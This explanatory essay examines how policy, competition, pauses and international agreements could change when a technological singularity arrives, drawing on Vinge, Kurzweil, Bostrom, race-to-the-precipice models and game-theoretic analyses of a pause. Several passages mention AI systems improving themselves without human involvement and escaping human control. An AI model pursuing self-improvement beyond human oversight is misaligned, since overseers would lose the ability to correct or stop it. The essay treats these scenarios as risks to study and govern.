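# How policy, regulation and control over technology affect whether and when a technological singularity arrives

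## What a transformative scenario is and how policy could change it

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technical progress, usually driven by machines that improve machines, becomes so fast that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Writers who expect one mostly extrapolate technical trends, such as cheaper chips and better programs, to a date when they cross some threshold. But companies build the machines, investors pay for them, and governments can tax, subsidise, license or forbid much of what both do. Even if the trends are real, how far the outcome depends on these decisions affects whether anyone can predict a date. The main terms need defining first, because different writers use them differently.

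### Singularity, intelligence explosion and their neighbours

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. On his view, a policy that sped up its construction would therefore have been good, provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

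The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought superhuman intelligence could arise in several ways, including through computer networks, brain–computer interfaces and improved human biology, and that once any of these succeeded, people would have to discard their existing models of the future. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and thought that fast progress without it would only make people rich. He also thought that laws against building machines with such intelligence only ensure that someone else builds them first.

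Later writers used the word more loosely, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves programs. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity, but he sees no reason to think that human minds are anywhere near the physical limit.

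In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad questions whether machine intelligence can grow as fast as a singularity requires. Even if it doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. In one model, which Thorstad takes from Nick Bostrom, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, but after 17.9 months the machine is already a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve becomes infinite a few days later. Thorstad thinks nobody has given good enough reasons to expect such growth to last. If he is right, the singularity in Chalmers's core sense probably will not arrive whatever governments do, though weaker but still very large economic changes remain possible.

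*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their more capable successors. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) includes both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. Self-improvement is "full" when no human takes part. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement has not happened and is not inevitable. It also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

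Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ on whether it must match an ordinary worker or the best professional in each field, so forecasts differ too. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Chalmers's standard is a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

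Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Because the term refers to consequences, a system well short of AGI might qualify if enough people used it, while a superintelligence would not qualify if neither it nor its work ever left the laboratory.

### Capability, deployment, change

That last distinction matters a lot for policy, and many predictions ignore it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, separates three events. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people build it into products and ordinary work. Finally, it measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. So a computer scientist who predicts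 AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

The gaps can be long or short. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past gaps will hold for software, which spreads over existing networks. Anthropic argues that some gaps do not depend on software. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot find out in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution.

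Rules can affect each event separately. A limit on training can prevent the capability from existing. A requirement that hospitals use only approved diagnostic systems holds back the use of a capability that already exists. Planning law, professional licensing and the rules for clinical trials may hold back the economic effect even after everyone has the software.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that companies first use their AI research systems internally. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin before any product was on sale. A law that applied only at public release would do nothing to prevent this, however strict it was.

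### The levers

"Policy" here includes decisions by companies as well as states, since a company can pause its own work or publish its own models. The available measures fall into five groups.

| Lever | What it includes | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, electricity, capital | A government refuses export licences for the most advanced chips |
| Development | Training rules, pauses | A law forbids training a larger model until auditors have tested the developer's safeguards |
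| Deployment | Licensing, liability | A developer must pay for damage that its system causes |
| Ownership and access | Secrecy, export limits, open release | A company publishes a trained model so that anyone can run it |
| Promotion | Public research, procurement | A defence ministry signs a large contract for AI software |

Actual measures often fall into more than one of these groups. Chan and colleagues suggest that authorities prepare ways to pause particular AI research jobs inside a data centre. This is a development rule, but it is enforced at the site of an input, the computing power (compute) used to train and run AI systems. The access lever can also work on its own. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its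 two newest models. The order changed who could use the models but did not remove them.

Promotion can be selective. Chan and colleagues list tools such as tax incentives, prizes, allocations of compute and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. They would use these to support safety research and treatments for neglected diseases, where they think ordinary incentives may fall short.

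### Delay, slowdown and cap

Policy can hold a technology back in three ways, which have very different effects on when it arrives. A delay adds a fixed amount of time, a slowdown lowers the rate of progress, and a cap forbids going past some level for as long as it is in force.

Suppose a capability lies six doublings beyond today's best systems and each doubling takes four months. The capability would then arrive in 24 months. A three-month pause in all progress would delay it to 27 months, and a rule that stretches every doubling to six months would delay it to 36. A cap set below the capability would delay it until somebody lifts the cap and the remaining doublings are complete.

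The four-month figure is the recent doubling time that Anthropic gives for the time horizon of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Six doublings multiply the horizon by 64. From the 12 hours that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon would grow to 768 hours, or about nineteen working weeks.

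The difference between a pause and a slowdown grows when the target is further away. If the target is twelve doublings away, the capability arrives in 48 months without any policy. The three-month pause still delays it by three months, but the slowdown now delays it by 24 months because it lengthens every doubling.

The example leaves out rivals, among other things that would matter in practice. If the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest competitor and only the leader pauses, the competitor reaches the capability in month 26 and the leader in month 27. The capability then arrives two months later instead of three, and a different company has it first. Anthropic objects to pausing alone for this reason, saying that one firm can do it immediately but that it mainly changes who is in front. The company favours having the option of a pause that several developers in several countries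 could verify.

The 27-month estimate also leaves out work that may continue during a pause or a cap. If a law stops large training runs while chip factories keep producing and researchers keep finding better methods, the first runs afterwards may make up part of the lost time. In that case, 27 months is an upper estimate of the delay from that policy.

The biggest simplification is the steady rate, because recursive self-improvement would make each doubling faster than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, as before, and each later one takes half as long as the previous one, six doublings take just under eight months. Chan and colleagues mention limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. A limit of one doubling every four months would change nothing in the steady case, where progress already runs at that rate, but in the accelerating case it would triple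 the wait from about eight months to 24. The effect of such a limit therefore depends on the underlying trend, which the forecasters disagree about.

### What policy could alter, and how anyone would know

Policy may alter whether a transformative scenario occurs, when it occurs, what form it takes and who controls it. Chalmers's argument leaves room for policy to affect whether it occurs, because it concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters". His defeaters include disasters, a lack of inclination to build such machines, and active prevention, and he says that considerations internal to AI cannot rule them out.

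The form a scenario takes depends partly on the order of events. Chan and colleagues describe AI models with dangerous biological skills arriving before adequate safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards came first, AGI could arrive on the same date with a much better outcome. On the question of control, Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for slowing AI development could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

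Much published work on these possibilities consists of scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could go, with no claim that it is the most likely one. A forecast is a claim about how likely an outcome is, and a conditional forecast holds only if a stated assumption is true, for example that no law slows development. Published work often mixes scenarios with forecasts. Anthropic describes three futures: the trend stalls, AI speeds up research that people still direct, or AI systems build their successors on their own. It says the evidence points to the second, but also that what happens depends on whether the trend continues and on "what we choose to do if it does", which makes its account conditional on policy.

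Sarma and colleagues explain why an ordinary forecast is of limited help in choosing policy. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns almost nothing about whether a particular law would lower that to 10% or leave it unchanged. They recommend asking how the projected date changes under different investment or diplomatic choices. Their analysis largely assumes that current investment and improvement will continue, and they list regulatory intervention among the things that could stop this.

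The causal question is whether, with circumstances otherwise the same, a measure adopted by a government or company would make the event less likely, change its timing or form, or put it under different control, and by how much. Answering it means comparing two histories, only one of which we can observe. Anthropic reports that the doubling time was seven months before the recent acceleration. At that rate, six doublings take 42 months, compared with 24 at the newer rate. That difference is larger than the delay from either the pause or the slowdown in the worked example. Someone who saw the capability arrive in month 36 could not tell from the date alone whether a law had delayed it or the trend had weakened by itself.

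Comparing periods with many rules to periods with few would not be enough either. Governments tend to legislate when a technology is advancing quickly and has frightened people, so strict rules may coincide with rapid progress even where they slow it down. An alarming forecast may also turn out wrong because people believed it and a restrictive law followed. Barbour argues in *Taming the machine*, a 2024 review of a book on technology regulation, that prophecy has always aimed at changing how people behave in the present.

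Each kind of evidence answers only part of the question of how policy affects a singularity. Theoretical arguments can show what would have to be true for a ban to fail, but not that it is true of AI. Some past bans and crash programmes have known results, though they involved technologies such as weapons or medicines, which are harder or easier to copy than software. Economists can measure how a past rule or subsidy changed patents or spending, usually by far less than an intelligence explosion would. Quantitative models can estimate what would have happened under a different policy, but they have to assume the strength of the effect being studied. The recent record of AI is directly relevant but covers only a few years. Wargames show how officials act in invented scenarios. Dated forecasts can be tested against events, but if a forecaster never stated which laws they assumed, we can learn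 little about the effect of those laws from a wrong forecast.

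## Arguments over whether competition makes a technology unstoppable

The most common argument that no law can prevent a singularity is that somebody else would ignore it. If one country forbids its companies to build superhuman machines, a rival can build them and gain the advantage. The best-known versions of this argument are short, and some of their premises are unstated.

### The case for inevitability

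Vinge argued that if a singularity can happen, it will. He wrote that progress towards it would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage that people will not give up.

This argument needs at least three premises. Building the machine must give its builder a large advantage. Somebody able to build it must be beyond the law's reach or know how to evade it. And those who obey the law must be unable to find and stop that builder in time. Vinge argues for the first premise and largely assumes the other two. Those are easier to accept for computer networks and brain–computer interfaces, two of his routes to superhuman intelligence, because engineers improve these technologies for ordinary reasons, often without recognising where the work leads. If the only practical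 route runs through data centres that cost billions of dollars, there are far fewer potential builders, and they are easier to find.

Vinge also left more possibilities open than the slogan suggests. Some of his contemporaries thought that a single neuron might compute far more than most people believed, which would put the computer hardware of 1992 up to ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. He accepted that, if they were right, hardware might stop improving before anything superhuman appeared. He also compared people to those who set off an avalanche and cannot stop it, but have some choice about the conditions in which it starts.

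Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Vinge added competition to his argument in 1993, ten years after first publishing it. They suggest adding a "competition explosion" to the explosions of intelligence and speed that Chalmers describes. The argument then depends not only on whether machine intelligence can improve itself but also on whether governments and companies will do whatever it takes to be first, and their past behaviour is evidence about that.

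Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of a singularity, relies less on rivalry than on the long record of growth in computing power. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought on 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Each type of hardware eventually reached its limits, but relays gave way to vacuum tubes, tubes to transistors and transistors to integrated circuits, so the overall growth continued. He told Spicer (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil Interview*, that the curve showed no effect of the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War. By that reasoning, regulation would hardly affect it either.

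Kurzweil's chart is too coarse to show whether events such as wars delayed computing. Suppose an event had held computing back by two years when power per dollar was doubling every three. Machines would then have offered about 1.6 times less power per dollar than they otherwise would have. Kurzweil's curve rises a trillionfold, so on his logarithmic chart a factor of 1.6 takes up less than 2% of the height, too little to notice. Yet two years is a large error when predicting an event in the next ten. A smooth line through a war also doesn't show that governments had no influence. Governments paid for several of the machines on the chart, including the tabulators of the 1890 census, a British codebreaking machine and the computers used in early space launches. War may have cut civilian spending on calculation while raising military spending, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

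Kurzweil's own equations also leave room for policy. He takes the power of computers per dollar, V, to be proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them, W. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to the computing people do with it. With constant spending this gives ordinary exponential growth:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so W grows at the constant rate ab.

To reproduce the faster growth in his data he adds the amount of money spent on computing, N:

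dW/dt = bNV, so W grows at the rate abN.

The growth rate is now proportional to spending. In these equations, a law that halved spending on computers would halve the rate of progress, which is a slowdown as defined earlier. Kurzweil assumes that this spending, N, rises exponentially by itself. That assumption builds the unimportance of policy into his model, so the smooth curve is not independent evidence that policy is unimportant.

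The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more careful version of the general idea, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom accepts that funding and other choices affect which capabilities come sooner and which later, but he doubts that they affect which ones people eventually obtain.

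A world that banned one kind of AI forever while continuing other research would be a counterexample to the conjecture, but a world that gave up all research would not, because the conjecture applies only if research continues. The conjecture therefore implies that no selective ban on an important capability lasts indefinitely. There is some reason to believe this, because research in permitted fields, such as chip design or neuroscience, tends to make the forbidden project cheaper, and the ban then has to become stricter to have the same effect. But the conjecture sets no deadline, so a ban that held for two centuries would be consistent with it and would make every current forecast of a singularity wrong. Fisher and Severini report that Bostrom thought in 2009 that superintelligence would probably come if current trends continued and if it was feasible at all, and that neither condition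 was guaranteed.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could explain why societies keep developing powerful technologies, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and the institutions they build around them, and some combinations produce more wealth or stronger armies. Societies with these combinations conquer or outcompete the others, or frighten them into copying. After enough rounds of competition, the surviving societies use the powerful technologies, whatever their members originally wanted. Nobody has to intend this result, and a society may adopt a technology that most of its people dislike because the alternative is subjection to a neighbour.

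Dafoe argues that competition makes a technology unstoppable only when the military or economic rivalry is intense and the technology makes a real difference to who wins. The Tokugawa shoguns, for example, restricted firearms in Japan for some 250 years, during most of which no foreign power seriously threatened the country. Scale matters most in his account. Selection can overwhelm local preferences over centuries and across many societies, but he allows that politics, culture and the interests of particular groups may decide what people build within one industry over a few years.

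Two things limit how far Dafoe's mechanism applies to a singularity. First, selection can act against a ruinous technology only after it has ruined some of the societies that adopted it. If the first superintelligence destroyed everyone, no societies would be left for selection to favour. Second, selection is powerful when many societies compete over many rounds. With two or three states at the frontier, the outcome may depend on what a few governments believe about each other, and those governments can also negotiate. The mechanism is a good reason to expect useful automation to spread in the long run, but it is little help in judging whether a singularity would arrive in 2030 or 2060.

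### Replies from the record of restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace disputes that AI is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building the weapon, whatever the other side does. But if whoever builds the most advanced AI is likely to lose control of it, and everyone would die as a result, winning is worth nothing. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, with or without a treaty. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning, as evidence that economic value alone does not make development inevitable.

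The argument depends on how dangerous governments believe the technology to be. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and the rewards of leadership very high will race, and a more pessimistic rival may then feel obliged to do the same. Grace's point still undermines the general form of Vinge's first premise, because the advantage of building a machine first depends on what the machine then does, and governments may change their minds about that.

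*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet internet. Maas notes that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began produced no weapons. People at the time often thought these technologies were inevitable. Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt technologies leave few traces, while dangerous weapons and failed treaties are easy to remember. We may also explain restraint away by assuming that a state gave up a technology because it knew the technology would not work.

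Maas accepts that this suspicion is sometimes right. In some of his cases, officials abandoned a project because they thought it too expensive, useless or redundant. In others, the reason was a bureaucratic quarrel or political instability. He finds only a few in which concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive. These few are the ones that count against Vinge, because his claim is about technologies that offer a compelling competitive advantage.

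Maas is also cautious about the prospects for restraining AI. In the past, a single state could more easily hold back when a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing to sell along the way, or when one institution controlled the whole line of work or the public disliked it. AI has these features weakly or not at all, and several competing companies sell intermediate versions. So his cases refute the claim that societies never forgo a promising technology, but they do not make a ban on AI likely. Many of them are also delays, some of decades, which would make a dated prediction wrong without refuting Bostrom's conjecture.

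The sociologist Donald MacKenzie questioned whether technical trends have any momentum of their own. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, and in later essays, he argued that a persistent trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers, managers and investors expect an improvement, so they pay for the work that produces it. A chip company that expects its competitors to double the number of transistors in two years has to plan to do the same. Its suppliers then prepare the equipment, its customers design products for those chips, and the doubling happens roughly on time.

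Kurzweil knew this explanation and cites Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". He rejects it in favour of a general law of evolution. His one good reason is that his curve begins decades before there was a chip industry to coordinate, so shared targets cannot explain the doublings of the 1920s. They may still explain why later progress was so regular, and possibly some of its speed. The choice of explanation matters for policy because, if a trend partly consists of expectations, a rule that investors believe will last can weaken the trend before the rule forbids anything. By the same reasoning, arguments that a technology is inevitable can affect its progress. Fisher and Severini observe that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first, which speeds up the work the believers thought unstoppable.

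### The Collingridge dilemma

Even without a rival, a government may act too late. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city that has just acquired its first cars can still plan around them, but it cannot foresee the suburbs. Fifty years later the congestion is obvious, but residents live twenty miles from work and depend on their cars.

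The Collingridge dilemma offers a different explanation of why technologies look unstoppable. A historian who begins at the moment of public alarm will always find the technology already entrenched, because strong investments, habits and jobs have built up around it by then. People might still have been able to direct it earlier. Collingridge therefore advised keeping decisions reversible and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can detect soon and correct cheaply.

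An intelligence explosion would make this advice hard to follow, because people might lose control very soon after learning of a danger. Kurzweil expects progress to escape human control eventually, so that people lose even the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". If he is right, governments have to make rules before they have the knowledge that would justify them.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and to let safety work delay no milestone by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake. Keeping both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final system without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If all computing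 power goes to safety and research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes just under three months. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit.

Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has at most 30 months in all. If safety research turns out to be less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy, and it has to make them before anyone knows how productive the research will be. This is Collingridge's dilemma with a deadline set by a foreign competitor. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and different inputs would give different thresholds.

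### A race in which caution costs speed

Vinge also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less capable, so rivals would favour the more dangerous versions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2016.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone equally. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with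 e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is very large, a skilled team can be careful and still win. The authors compare three cases, in which a team knows nobody's capability, only its own, or everyone's. In each case they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

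If two teams with full enmity (e = 1) and capabilities between 0 and μ = 2 know neither team's capability, each wins half the time when both choose the same safety s. A team that then raises its safety by a small amount x gains x/2, because the extra safety benefits it only when it wins. But its chance of winning falls by x/μ, or x/2, and a victory is worth s, so it loses sx/2. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is below 1, so both teams choose full safety.

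If each team knows its own capability, caution becomes a greater disadvantage. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It gains nothing by losing, so it will do this whenever some safety would remain. The leader therefore lowers its own safety to Δ, so that the rival would need a safety level below zero to win. A leader who is 0.3 ahead wins, but takes a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is five in twelve.

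| What each of the two teams knows | Safety of the winner | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the rival, up to 1 | 42% |

This race is more dangerous when the leader knows its rival's progress, because it then knows exactly how much safety it must give up. If skill matters less, with capabilities between 0 and 1, the three chances of disaster become 50%, 67% and 67%. Lower enmity reduces the danger. With enmity (e) at ½ and the original range of capabilities, a team that knows both teams' capabilities needs a lead of only 0.5 to be completely safe, and the average chance of disaster falls from 42% to 23%.

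More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With full enmity and each team knowing only its own capability, each of n teams sets its safety at its capability divided by n. Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from one in three to two in three. But if teams barely mind losing (enmity below one seventh) and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, adding a third team makes the race slightly safer, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can be more cautious.

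The model shows that competition can turn a safe outcome into a dangerous one even when every team would rather avoid disaster. This conclusion depends mainly on three premises: safety precautions slow a team down, the first AI determines the outcome for everyone, and the teams have no way to make a binding agreement. If safety research also made systems more useful, for example, a careful team might win. The model cannot show that nobody can stop a race, though people sometimes cite it for this, because it gives teams no option to stop. Each team chooses only how careful to be, and one of them always builds the AI, at a date the model doesn't specify.

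### An agreement that becomes harder to keep

Unlike the race model, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) allows two countries to agree to stop improving their most capable systems while they continue safety research. Each country may then cheat. The leader is six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

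This makes it slow to catch a leader who has stopped. At first 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, but as the gap closes there is less left to copy, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own, much slower research. With steady research speeds, the catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. For u = 3.9 the factor is 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader about a year. Gan's full calibration, in which research speeds up, also has a catch-up time of 12 months at the start of the pause.

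The catch-up time then shrinks, even if both countries comply perfectly. Neither country's systems improve during the pause, so an inspector who looked only at the capability gap would see no change, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples every year. He also assumes diminishing returns, so that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its speed. Research capacity therefore doubles every year. A country that starts cheating after one year of compliance has the same capability as before but twice the research capacity. It would need 8.6 months to catch up, or 5.7 months if it started after two years. Each doubling of research capacity cuts the catch-up time by much less than half because diffusion does not speed up with compute.

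The shorter the time, the more likely inspectors must be to discover a secret programme in any given month. Whether the countries would pay for this depends on payoffs that Gan chooses for illustration. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half of the control both under the agreement and in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four outcomes are then worth the following to each country:

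- both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- it advances and the rival never responds: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- it waits while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they end up in a race that both like less than a joint pause. Monitoring can change this. If inspectors discover a secret programme while the other country can still catch up, that country restarts its own, and the cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32% chance of discovery within this catch-up time is enough to make cheating worth no more than complying, which has a payoff of 2.5. As the catch-up time shrinks, the required chance stays the same but inspectors have less time to achieve it, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating.

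| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter it | Do both countries still gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. If each country also verifies that the other matches its safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable. For comparison, Plan A, a published scenario of US–Chinese cooperation, includes a five-year pause.

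Gan has therefore described circumstances in which rivals who distrust each other would both choose to stop, for a time, out of self-interest. This refutes the claim that competition always defeats restraint, but it doesn't predict restraint, because an open race is also an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to race, neither gains by pausing alone. Even at the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would escape timely discovery 68% of the time.

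The payoffs matter as much as the chips do, and small changes in them support quite different conclusions. In a numerical version of Grace's argument, the risk a country runs by advancing alone rises from 20% to more than 34%, while the other numbers stay the same. A secret advance is then worth less than compliance, so no monitoring is needed to prevent it.

Later in the game, however, a high enough risk has the opposite effect. If a race carries a risk above 53%, with the other numbers at their original values, a country that discovers cheating does better to go on waiting than to respond. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so inspections don't deter cheating. This happens when Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those of the scenario behind his calibration, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first, no agreement can hold. After 6.1 months of safety research,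 a race has become safe enough to make the threat credible, but after 10.4 months the growth of compute again prevents any agreement from holding. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation is worth so little that, at the original cost of monitoring, the agreement lasts barely more than a day or two.

The result also depends on what counts as winning. In the main example, a country loses its strategic position as soon as the other overtakes its frozen systems. This assumption fits a world in which a temporary lead is decisive, perhaps because a government can use it in a war. If all that matters is who first builds an AI that surpasses human experts in every field, the follower gains nothing by cheating in this example. Even if it cheated throughout a 36-month pause, the leader would restart on schedule and get there first, in month 39.6, because its own research is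 much faster. However, rivals of similar strength have less time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could begin at the original cost of monitoring.

The shrinking catch-up time depends on a single premise, that compute keeps growing while research stops. In Gan's companion paper, the same premise allows a developer that starts a year late to repeat the original research path, month for month, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Alternatively, it could keep using half and make up some of the lost time. Gan assumes compute will grow but acknowledges that a pause might change the incentive to invest. His proof that the catch-up time must fall requires the follower's research capacity to grow. If an agreement also stopped the installation of new chips, and nothing else made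 research faster, a secret programme would need as long to catch up in the third year as in the first.

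## Technologies that governments stopped, slowed or hastened

Gan's two countries are hypothetical, but real governments have held back several technologies that people wanted and have pushed others forward. In each case it helps to ask how strong the incentive was, who restrained or promoted the technology, by what means, for how long, and what ended the effort.

### Nuclear power in the United States and France

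In the early 1970s the United States and France both planned large fleets of nuclear power stations, using much the same American type of reactor. American utilities hoped for cheap electricity. France had little oil or gas of its own and wanted to depend less on foreign fuel after the 1973 oil shock.

American regulators never banned nuclear reactors, but they added many rules for building them. According to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so crews had to tear out completed work. The shortest construction time rose from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s. Excluding interest, plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less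 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Some of the rules were overdue, since designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

The French government chose one reactor type in 1974, and the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered 16 reactors that year. Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* reports that the number in operation rose from 15 to 55 during the 1980s. Each took about six years to build, because EDF had a list of suitable sites and ordered a standard design in bulk. EDF also controlled its own prices. According to LSE's *Pricing power* (2023), half the money for the expansion came from EDF's revenue and half from capital markets, where its steady income made borrowing easier. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants now supply over 80% of French electricity,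 according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*.

Nuclear construction costs have followed different paths in different countries, which suggests that policy made the difference. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that costs rose much less outside the United States and concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. Costs fell steadily in South Korea, where a single company designs, builds and runs every plant, according to the Breakthrough Institute's publication of the same title. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that Chinese costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed level. Between the 1960s and the 2000s,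 costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. Liu and colleagues credit China's domestic suppliers, stable rules and low-interest state finance for its lower costs.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, dispute the optimistic reading of nuclear construction costs. Overnight costs leave out the interest that builds up during a delay, and delay is one of the main effects of regulation. The French figures also omit €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs, and the Korean figures come from the utility and were not independently audited. The missing French costs would add only 14% to the total, far too little to close the gap with the United States. The objection to the Korean data matters more, because South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell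 in the modern era.

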